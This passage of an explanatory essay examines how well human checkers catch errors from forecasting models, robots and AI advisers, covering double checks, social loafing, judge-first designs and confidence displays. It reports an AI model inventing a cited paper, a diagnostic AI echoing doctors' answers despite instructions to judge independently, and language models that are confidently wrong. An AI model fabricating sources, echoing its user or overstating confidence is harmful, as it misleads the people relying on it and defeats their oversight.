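Carlsen checked far more sources than the rule did, so the result raises the question of what extra information is worth. Psychologists who study judgement often divide accuracy into parts. In a simplified form of their equation,

**accuracy = P × M × C**

Here accuracy is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. *P* is how well the available information could predict the weather if used perfectly, *M* is how closely the forecaster's weighting of the evidence matches the best weighting, and *C* is how consistently the forecaster applies their own weighting from day to day.

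For example, if *P* is 0.80, *M* is 0.95 and *C* is 0.90, accuracy is 0.68. New data then raise *P* to 0.85, but the forecaster has more to weigh in the same time and does it less consistently, so *C* falls to 0.80. Accuracy drops to 0.65 despite the better information.

In *Effects of improved information on the components of skill in weather forecasting*, Stewart, Heideman and colleagues (1992) treated skill as a set of components that better information can affect separately. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a new satellite can raise *P*, but a simple statistical formula may help more if the forecaster is inconsistent.

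Forecasters seem to be consistent in at least some tasks. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), Stewart and colleagues found that temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate, in contrast to many studies of experts in other fields. The forecasters did better than an operational forecasting model and about as well as a linear model, which weights each piece of information the same way every time. They also agreed closely with one another, which is reassuring about consistency but means that a colleague's second opinion will often repeat the first.

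Ramsdale, of Britain's Met Office, described in 2024 how forecasters with more than ten years' experience had seen a huge increase in the quantity and quality of their data. Forecasters now also have to predict the effects of the weather, which means looking at population and land use, but they don't get more time before a forecast is due.

### Snellman's warning

Forecasters may also stop weighing the evidence. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned of "meteorological cancer", a gradual decline in forecasters' own contribution. A forecaster could come to work, accept the automated guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman, who ran scientific services for the weather service's western region, thought many already did.

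Snellman partly blamed the incentives. Forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticised if they were wrong but seldom praised if they were right. Those who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had reason to follow the guidance even when it looked doubtful. Snellman also asked how people who had accepted the guidance every ordinary day could perform well in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who play important matches without practising.

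The early evidence for the warning was weak. Forecasts for Chicago got slightly worse over six years and then improved, which was consistent with the warning, but Snellman acknowledged that there were other possible explanations.

From December 1975, the western region ranked its offices every week by how much they improved on MOS's rain probabilities. That winter, the offices improved on MOS by more than ever before in the later periods of the forecast. This suggests that forecasters could have been doing better before the rankings began. But every office took part, so there was no comparison group, and the weather that winter may have been unusually hard to predict with MOS.

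The region's airport forecasts showed that a score can fail to reflect what people contribute. Between March and September 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, and MOS only 11%, yet the two got about the same official score from the weather service. Snellman thought the forecasters were clearly better for practical purposes. But forecasters who predict low cloud more often will also catch more of it, so a full comparison would have to include false alarms.

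McCarthy, Purcell and Ball (2007), in *Project Phoenix*, describe a stronger test, a two-week experiment in Winnipeg in 2001. Three forecasters started from an automated text forecast and revised it using radar, satellite images, surface observations and balloon measurements, with no other model output. Their forecasts were much better than the automated ones, which is unsurprising because they had newer data. They were also significantly better than the official forecasts by colleagues who also had all the models.

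The centre repeated the experiment a few months later with the same result, then turned it into a training course. More than a dozen groups took a one-week version, including one made up of recent graduates, and every group beat the official forecasts at least slightly. The official forecasters had the extra guidance, so they should have won if it had simply been useful.

One explanation, from Snellman, is that forecasters who can lean on a model stop analysing the weather for themselves. But the Phoenix teams also knew they were in an experiment and were being scored closely, which may have made them work harder, while the official forecasters had a normal shift's workload. A fairer test would have given a second special team the full guidance and scored both teams the same way. The results also concern short-range forecasts, where fresh observations are most useful, so they don't support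 forecasting next week's weather without a model.

### AI models and automated text

AI has helped forecasters with particular tasks for several years. Route Fifty's *AI and machine learning are improving weather forecasts* (2022) describes a project that began in 2017 and used machine learning to predict rain that would be unusually heavy for its location. Its developers presented it as a way to help experienced forecasters, who are good at combining information but have limited memory and attention.

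The newer AI weather models predict the weather as a whole and now run operationally. They are a less independent check on conventional models than they appear. They learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, but they typically start from the same estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which forecasting centres build from the same observations. If those observations underestimate a storm over the Pacific, the forecaster may see an AI model and a conventional one agree on a forecast with too little wind on the coast.

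Conventional models share inputs too. One of the two US models that Novak and colleagues studied took the conditions at the edges of its map from a six-hour-old run of the other. A new radar image or a report from a ship is a better check on the starting conditions than another model that used them. Comparing models is still useful for finding errors in how they calculate how the weather will develop, since different methods are less likely to produce the same error.

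AI models could reduce what forecasters add by correcting steady biases, but forecasters could still add as much in unusual weather. A steady bias, such as too much sun in every autumn forecast, is the easiest kind of fault for software to learn and remove, and correcting one accounted for most of Carlsen's gains. Novak and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that statistical corrections work poorly for unusual weather because there are few past cases to learn from, and an AI model trained on past weather may have the same difficulty.

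The 15% improvement from large departures from MOS doesn't show whether departing from an AI model helps. Forecasters had used MOS for decades and knew its tendencies, while an AI model may fail in unfamiliar situations and change with each new version. A weather service could test this by saving the AI forecast each forecaster saw and every change the forecaster made, then scoring the forecasts before and after the changes.

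Forecast text was automated long before today's language models. By 2009 the US weather service automatically generated its standard text forecasts from numbers that forecasters had edited, and the Phoenix teams also started from text written by software. A language model that writes the text may add claims that the numbers don't support, such as a risk of ice at 45°F. A forecaster can easily catch these by comparing the text with the numbers, but that comparison won't reveal a wrong number, because the text is based on it.

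### What other professions lack

*Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) describes how the US weather service has for decades routinely compared its forecasters' predictions with computer forecasts. The Weather Prediction Center publishes temperature comparisons that begin in 1972, a kind of record most other experts lack. These comparisons require the service to keep the computer's forecast as it was before anyone edited it. A hospital that stores only the final version of an AI-drafted note can't tell later which errors the doctor corrected or introduced.

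Forecasters soon see whether they were right, which helps them learn how confident to be. Doctors often learn of their mistakes much later or not at all. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) found that US forecasters could state reliable probabilities, meaning that when they give a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

Forecasts also do not affect the weather, so a forecaster who rejects a model's prediction of rain can still find out whether the model was right. By contrast, if a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis and the patient recovers after treatment, the patient might have recovered anyway, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other diagnosis.

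Disagreement is easier to notice in forecasting because the sources give numbers for the same place and time in the same units. A lawyer comparing an AI's summary with a long judgment has to work out which passages deal with the same point before seeing any conflict. Software could show some of these conflicts more clearly, but an omission would still be harder to notice because the summary would contain nothing to compare with the missing passage.

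Even forecasters get little practice with large errors. A forecaster with 14 real opportunities a year to improve a temperature forecast would need about seven years to see 100 of them, and the weather service may have replaced the model several times by then.

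## Adding a second human checker

Organisations often assign a second person to catch errors the first might miss. Airliners have two pilots, many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs, and breast screening programmes in much of Europe have traditionally had two radiologists read each mammogram. If the two people miss errors independently, far fewer errors should get past both than past either one alone.

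Engineers use the same reasoning when they add backup parts. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) that this reasoning may not apply to people because, unlike parts, people know about each other. A person may check less carefully when a colleague is checking too, which psychologists call social loafing. A second checker who sees the first one's answer may also be influenced by it. In either case, the two checks are no longer independent, and the equations for dependent checks show how quickly the benefit shrinks.

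### Crews and single operators

In an experiment that Skitka reported to NASA and published in 2000 with Mosier and Burdick, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They did the simulated flight task described earlier, with an aid that failed to report six events and gave six wrong directions. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do.

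On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If the two people in a pair had made errors independently at these rates, and either could have stopped an error, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong directions. The experiment was large enough to detect gains of that size, but it could easily have failed to detect a smaller one, such as half an error in six.

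Social loafing is only one possible reason for the result. The co-pilots may have been busy with their sums, and they had to speak up before the pilot pressed the wrong button. Cymek and colleagues note that nobody measured how often each person checked, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Skitka also tested simpler remedies. Showing half of the participants the word "Verify" with each of the aid's directions had no significant effect. Each participant also received one of three sets of instructions.

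| What participants learned beforehand | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's directions | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must verify the aid's directions | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must verify, and why people make omission and commission errors | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the explanation of the two errors made a reliable difference. The order to verify may have helped a little, but with about 32 crews or individuals in each row, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The explanation did not reduce omissions, probably because nothing prompts people to check for an event that the aid fails to report, whereas a wrong direction at least gives them something to check.

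The result gives some support to the EU's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. But even the trained group followed 43% of the wrong directions. Participants also started the task straight after the training, whereas an employee who took a course last year may remember less of it.

In a parallel study published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues put 48 airline pilots in a NASA simulator. According to Skitka, automation bias was still a problem in these professional crews. But all the pilots flew in pairs, so the study can't show how much a partner helped. The nearest comparison is with a different group of pilots in another experiment, who flew alone and all shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

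### Social loafing

Manzey's group in Berlin measured effort directly, using a simulated chemical plant. Software reported the state of a reaction chamber and the action it would take in response, and participants could open two readings to verify this. They also had to do mental arithmetic and replace coolant. In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, half of the 36 participants worked alone. The others learned that a crewmate at the next workstation was checking the same software and that only their joint result would count. A partition separated the two, and they were not allowed to talk.

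People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the software's 144 outputs, while people with a partner each checked 85. Together, the two partners checked 125 different outputs, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

If both members of a pair had checked at the solo rate and chosen outputs independently, they would have covered about 137 outputs, 25 more than one person working alone. Reduced effort eliminated roughly half of that possible gain. The remaining gain of 13 may be real, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance. Most of it came in the first eight minutes. Over the 48-minute session, people working alone checked slightly more as they went on, while people with partners checked slightly less.

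The software in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could measure how much people checked but not whether they caught failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier experiment that did include failures. People with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller when participants expected to hear afterwards how well each had done.

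In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring and believed that only the team's performance mattered found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and two people found more failures than one. The feedback was due after the experiment, so expecting it must have been enough to change how people worked.

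Whether lost effort cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how good one person is. If each member of a pair catches a share *y* of the errors, and their misses are independent, the pair catches

**1 − (1 − y)²**

The last column of the table shows how far each person's catch rate can fall before two people catch no more errors than one person working alone.

| One person alone catches | Two catch, with no loss of effort | Fall in each person's catch rate that cancels the gain |
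|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 46% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% |
| 90% | 99% | 24% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 9% |

A 25% fall in each checker's catch rate therefore cancels the gain from adding a second checker only if one person alone would catch about 89% of errors or more. When a single checker would miss many errors, adding a second helps even if effort drops considerably. But managers are probably most eager to add a second checker to tasks people already do carefully, such as checking a morphine dose, and in these tasks a smaller drop in effort is enough to cancel the gain.

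It is also reasonable for people to put somewhat less effort into checking when a colleague is checking too. By the earlier rule, a check that catches 70% of errors is worth up to 17 minutes if the output is wrong once in 100 times and an error wastes 40 hours. If a colleague will catch 60% of the same errors anyway, the check is worth only about seven minutes. This reasoning becomes a problem when both people follow it and each overestimates how much the other is doing.

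The loss may also grow with the size of the group. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who assumed that each added person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, two or three people do better than one, but larger groups eventually do worse. For example, if one person catches 90% of errors and each added person lowers everyone's rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of 90), three people together catch about 95% and five catch 89%.

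### Checking one after the other

The Berlin pairs worked in parallel, without seeing each other's results, but in many workplaces the second person receives the first one's finished work. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first person made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

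When two people check products in sequence, the second sees few faults. If 5% of products are faulty and the first person catches 90% of the faults, only about 0.5% of the products that reach the second person are faulty. The second person therefore gets little practice at finding faults and has good evidence that checking rarely finds any. Someone who supervises a very reliable machine is in much the same position.

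In their own experiment, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch used a machine as the first checker. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received images on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could log which parts they inspected. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed five of the 24 defects on the last 80.

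People who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. They inspected about as much of each board, took about as long, and felt just as responsible for the task. Monitoring their mouse movements would not have revealed the problem. The researchers think these participants paid less attention to what they were looking at, as some students seem to have done in the life-support experiment.

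Brewer Gillham (2023), in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, reports that people caught fewer defects later in the task, after they had seen the robot succeed many times. Those successes may explain this, but the robot missed nothing earlier in the task, so the experiment can't show that people's performance declined. It also can't show whether participants treated the robot as a teammate or as a reliable tool, because nobody received boards marked by another person.

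Despite the lower catch rate, the person and the robot together probably did better than a person alone. On the last 80 boards, the robot found 19 of the 24 defects and the participants working with it found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 22. People working alone would have found about 20 if they did as well on the other defects as on the five the robot missed. If the participants working with the robot had looked as attentively as people working alone, the total would have been about 23.

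People don't always do less in a team. In a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, participants packed cotton balls into gift bags alone, with another person, or with a robot. They filled about the same number of bags and made about the same number of mistakes in all three conditions. Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested that their measurements may have been too crude to detect a difference. Another possible reason is that an unpacked bag is easy to see, whereas no one can tell afterward whether someone looked at a circuit board attentively.

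The first person may also relax, knowing that somebody else will check. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes a site that kept adding checks to an error-prone task until there were seven. Everyone checked at the same time, and each person probably assumed that somebody else was doing it properly. The story is second-hand, and its teller admits that the number may be exaggerated.

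Human Reliability also summarises a 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues, who found only nine quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare and no evidence that two people were better than one. The review largely consists of the experiments described above, so it adds little independent confirmation. Two studies of aviation automation failures and three of simulated chemical plants appear to be the work of Skitka, Mosier and the Berlin group. The other four studies, on proofreading and visual search, had mixed results. Pairs sometimes found more surface errors, while individuals found more errors that depended on context.

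### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals distinguish between independent and primed double checks. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer, and then the two compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second nurse the answer, for example by asking a colleague to confirm that a syringe contains 5 mg of morphine. The colleague can read the label and agree without looking at the prescription. The check then catches a wrong syringe but not a dose that differs from the prescription.

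Some checks are even weaker. Human Reliability's article describes nurses who joked about the "goldfish check", in which one nurse holds up a bag of clear fluid across the room and the other confirms that it contains no goldfish.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

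| Check on doses that required an independent double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| None or incomplete | 231 | 6.5% |

Double-checking made no significant difference to the number or severity of errors on these doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about their effect. It is also inconclusive about primed checks, because the group without a full double check was small and the results are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher.

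Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for about a quarter of them. Errors occurred in 29 of every 100 doses that they double-checked and 37 of every 100 that they did not, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, an article from PCHSS, a research centre where Westbrook works. If double-checking caused the whole difference, nurses had to double-check about 12 or 13 doses to prevent one error. At an average of 6.4 minutes per check, that took about 80 minutes.

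Westbrook and colleagues suggest that double checks work better when nurses use their judgement about when one is needed. This is reasonable, but the nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check or not. Careful nurses may both ask for more double checks and make fewer errors, which would exaggerate the benefit. Nurses may also have asked for help mainly with difficult doses, which would hide some of the benefit.

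*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double checking, one found no significant difference, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 studies measured whether double checking reduced harm to patients.

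The study that found no significant difference was an experiment with planted errors, in which two nurses still caught a larger share of the errors than one. Pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient with either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or the sedative midazolam, which required only one. A single nurse caught the wrong dose in 9% of cases, and two nurses caught it in 33%. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%.

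These gains are too large to come only from adding a second independent check. If one nurse catches 9% of wrong doses, two nurses working independently should catch about 17%. For the wrong drug, they should catch about 79%. The nurses may have helped each other by discussing the case. They may also be warier of insulin than of midazolam, in which case the second nurse didn't cause all of the difference. With 43 pairs in total, chance could also account for much of it.

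The review also shows how double checks fail in practice. In a British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps of a double check at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. An independent calculation is one of the few steps that can catch the first nurse's arithmetic mistakes. In the insulin experiment, some junior nurses did not correct an error made by a more senior colleague. They failed at *r*, the last of the four steps in catching an error, which a hospital can't fix by asking nurses to check more carefully.

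*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of opioid administration, the typical participant carried out only one of the seven items on the double-check list, and just under half of participants checked the dose.

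*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital incidents, found that errors were less likely to be harmful if staff had double-checked the drug. The audit included only cases where an error had already occurred, so it can't show how many errors the double checks prevented.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, responded to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agrees that good studies are scarce but still supports independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of Italian hospitals, quotes the institute's advice to use them selectively so that they don't become a ritual. Selective checking fits the Australian results better than a rule requiring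 double checks for most drugs on the ward, although nobody seems to have compared the two policies in a good trial.

### Two readers of a mammogram

Breast screening gives the clearest evidence that a second person can help. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined 17 comparisons of double with single reading. Two readers found more cancers than one but also called back more women for further tests. When the programme had a procedure for settling disagreements, such as asking a third reader, the odds of detecting a cancer were 2% to 15% higher than with one reader, and the odds of a recall were 4% to 8% lower.

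A second checker can add false alarms, so the procedure for resolving disagreements matters. Suppose each reader wrongly objects to 5% of healthy scans, independently. If either reader can order a recall, nearly 10% of healthy women will come back for tests. If a third reader reviews every disagreement and is right about most of them, that share can fall below 5%. Arbitration lets a second person raise *c* in the formula for residual error without raising *f*, the rate at which people spoil correct output.

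A second reader finds few additional cancers relative to the extra work. If one reader finds six cancers in every 1,000 women, an increase of 2% to 15% means finding roughly one more cancer for every 1,100 to 8,300 women whose scans are read twice. Screening programmes may still think this worthwhile, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a specialist can read a mammogram very quickly.

Radiologists are better second checkers than the nurses or the students because each can read the whole scan without hearing the other's opinion, and each has to record a verdict. The programme can also compare those verdicts later with the cancers that turn up and identify which reader missed one. These individual results resemble the feedback that restored the advantage of pairs in Cymek's experiment.

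Taylor and Potts also looked at ten comparisons of radiologists with and without computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas. The software had no significant effect on how many cancers radiologists found and led to more recalls. These comparisons predate modern AI, so they don't show that a human second reader is better than a current model.

### Two pilots on ordinary flights

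Airline pilots have clearer roles than two nurses at a bedside. One flies the aircraft and the other monitors, and both train for their roles. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports that cockpit observers recorded 899 departures from procedure on 60 ordinary flights, about 15 per flight. The crews caught only a minority of them.

Most of these lapses did no harm. A pilot may notice a colleague making a routine call a few seconds late and sensibly say nothing, so the share that crews corrected probably understates how much they noticed. The observers recorded pilots' own lapses, not false information from a computer. But 391 of the 899 were lapses in monitoring, where a trained, awake second person was in the cockpit and the second check still didn't take place as the airline intended.

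### When a second person is worth the time

The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. If a second doctor reviewed the same drafts independently and did equally well, the pair would catch about 56% of the errors. If sharing the job reduced each doctor's catch rate by a quarter, they would still catch 44%, compared with 33% for one doctor. These estimates are too high, because an error that one doctor finds plausible will often seem plausible to another. A second review also doubles the time spent, which could remove any reason to use the AI.

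A second doctor who sees that a colleague has approved the draft is in a worse position, like the inspectors who followed the robot. The approval suggests that the draft is fine, and the draft already supplies an answer. A clinic can hide the approval, but it can avoid the draft's influence only by having somebody answer the patient's message before reading the draft. This takes longer, but working out the answer first is what makes a second nurse's calculation independent.

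It is often better to give the second person a different task. A pharmacist who compares the reply with the patient's medication list can catch a dangerous interaction that two doctors would miss if both read only the message. The pharmacist also can't assume that the doctor has already made that comparison.

Human Reliability's article on checking includes an example. Its author used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, to help summarise research, and the model invented a paper, with page numbers and results. The author published the reference, and a reader later noticed the error when she looked for the paper and couldn't find it.

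## Changes to the task that raise the catch rate

An employer can change how the first checker works instead of adding a second one. Some remedies prepare the checker, for example by explaining the types of error, promising individual feedback or staging a few failures in training, but the changes below alter the task itself. Each affects particular steps of the catch rate, and several also seem to make people reject more of the machine's correct advice.

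### Judging the case before seeing the advice

People who have already committed to an answer can see at once whether the machine's answer differs. That should raise *n*, the chance of noticing a conflict. It may also raise *s*, because a disagreement gives them a reason to look something up.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early experiment with AI advice involving 199 people in the United States. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong for a quarter of the meals. In some versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. Three other versions used "cognitive forcing", meant to make people think for themselves. In one, participants answered first and could then revise. In another, they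 waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did no better than picking from the list at random. The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals.

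The bottom row can be calculated from the other two because the AI was wrong on one meal in four. This suggests why the forcing designs hardly changed overall accuracy. They raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

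Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise. The system could also produce a table comparing the two opinions.

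| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher. They took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for doctors who answered first, but this difference could also be due to chance. The 75% comes from doctors who knew they would get a second attempt with the AI's help, so some may have tried less hard the first time.

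Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial has no catch rate. Since the AI scored higher than the doctors, any arrangement that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores, even if they caught fewer of its mistakes. But in the 146 cases where doctors answered first, their score for diagnosis and next steps fell 12 times after they saw the AI's advice and rose 52 times.

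Seeing the doctor's view first also changed the AI's answer, even though the researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering that view. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the model had received the doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it had received the case alone. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The gap for diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the sample covered just two of the trial's six cases and another AI model judged which answers matched.

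When a doctor makes a mistake, the AI may therefore repeat it and appear to agree. This lowers *a* in the formula because the second opinion no longer reveals the error. If the AI adopts a correct diagnosis from the doctor, the doctor has one fewer AI error to catch but learns nothing from the agreement. A clinic can avoid the problem, even if the doctor judges first, by giving the AI only the case and saving its answer before anyone enters the doctor's.

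*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller experiment, with 19 veterinary radiologists, that provides evidence on what happens when the AI is wrong. Each radiologist read 40 animal X-rays and looked for 33 possible findings. Eight recorded their own diagnoses before they saw the AI's, and 11 saw the AI's at once. The next table covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most certain.

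| Radiologists' accuracy | Judged first | Saw the AI at once |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 66% | 62% |
| AI right | 94% | 96% |

With so few radiologists, both differences could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, they mean that judging first gains four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right. It would therefore reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

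Judging first took about as long as seeing the AI at once, at around three minutes per image. But the radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial judgements, and revised just 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, they said they would seek a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. Committing to an answer first may protect people from the AI's errors partly by making them less willing to reconsider in general.

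### Passages or explanations beside the answer

Another approach is to put the evidence next to the machine's answer, which makes checking easier and should raise *s*. The kind of evidence matters a great deal. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the US public to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. Participants had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, or an explanation written by a language model.

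| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Time for a correct verdict | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

The calculated rows follow from the two above them. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

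**(acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6**

With explanations, readers accepted (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%, of the wrong answers, so they caught only about 40%. Irons and colleagues likewise found that people with explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either of the other groups. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people who accepted nearly everything also accepted nearly all the correct answers. A company that tracked only overall accuracy could miss that explanations made people worse at catching errors.

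If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, those who read explanations would misjudge about 5% of answers, compared with 10% for those who read the full article and 16% for those who read passages. But someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would also be wrong 5% of the time. Rejecting a correct answer also often leads only to a second look, whereas a wrong answer that a reader accepts gets used.

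The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The explanations actually came from the same model that had produced the answers, and the researchers had asked it to justify each answer, right or wrong. Some of its explanations disputed the answer anyway, but a model told to look for faults would probably have been more useful. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. This fits the earlier rule about when a check is worth making.

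Passages were a good compromise for simple checks. They cut the time by more than a quarter, and for short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of evidence. For lists and summaries, people did best with the full article, although the difference between the full article and the passages was not statistically significant.

Passages can also lower *a*. Software that retrieves paragraphs resembling the answer may never show the reader a fact that the answer left out. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, for example, the software may not retrieve the paragraph about penicillin. The experiment can't show how many more people would open a source if it were already on the screen, because the researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely looked at the evidence.

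The wording of the advice may also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, participants' decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without the AI. But people may have paid less attention to the flags, in which case they would also have benefited less from correct ones. The pilot experiments on displays that describe and displays that recommend gave conflicting results.

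### Confidence shown for each answer

If a system displays its confidence in each answer, people can focus their checking where errors are most likely. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this in their icing experiment with 30 instructor pilots. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated confidence information. The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls and judged the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, so the display seems to have helped them resolve the conflict (*r*) as well as notice it.

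Displaying a machine's confidence can only help if confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Suppose 50 of a machine's 1,000 answers are wrong, and an expert has time to check 100. If the 100 least confident answers include 40 of the errors, the expert can find up to 40. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, those 100 answers will include only about five errors. The expert might then be worse off than with no display, because the other 45 errors would have reassuringly high confidence scores.

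Researchers can measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reported 0.47 for the factual answers of a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and about two thirds of its factual answers were highly confident and wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence was largely independent of accuracy, and that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from the user.

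Unreliable confidence scores seem to be at least partly fixable. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a model before and after calibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match how often the model is right. Before calibration, the model was right on 24% of questions where its confidence was at least 0.7 and 7% where it was below 0.3. After calibration, those rates were 78% and 10%. Users could act on that difference, since a high-confidence answer was nearly eight times as likely to be right as a low-confidence one.

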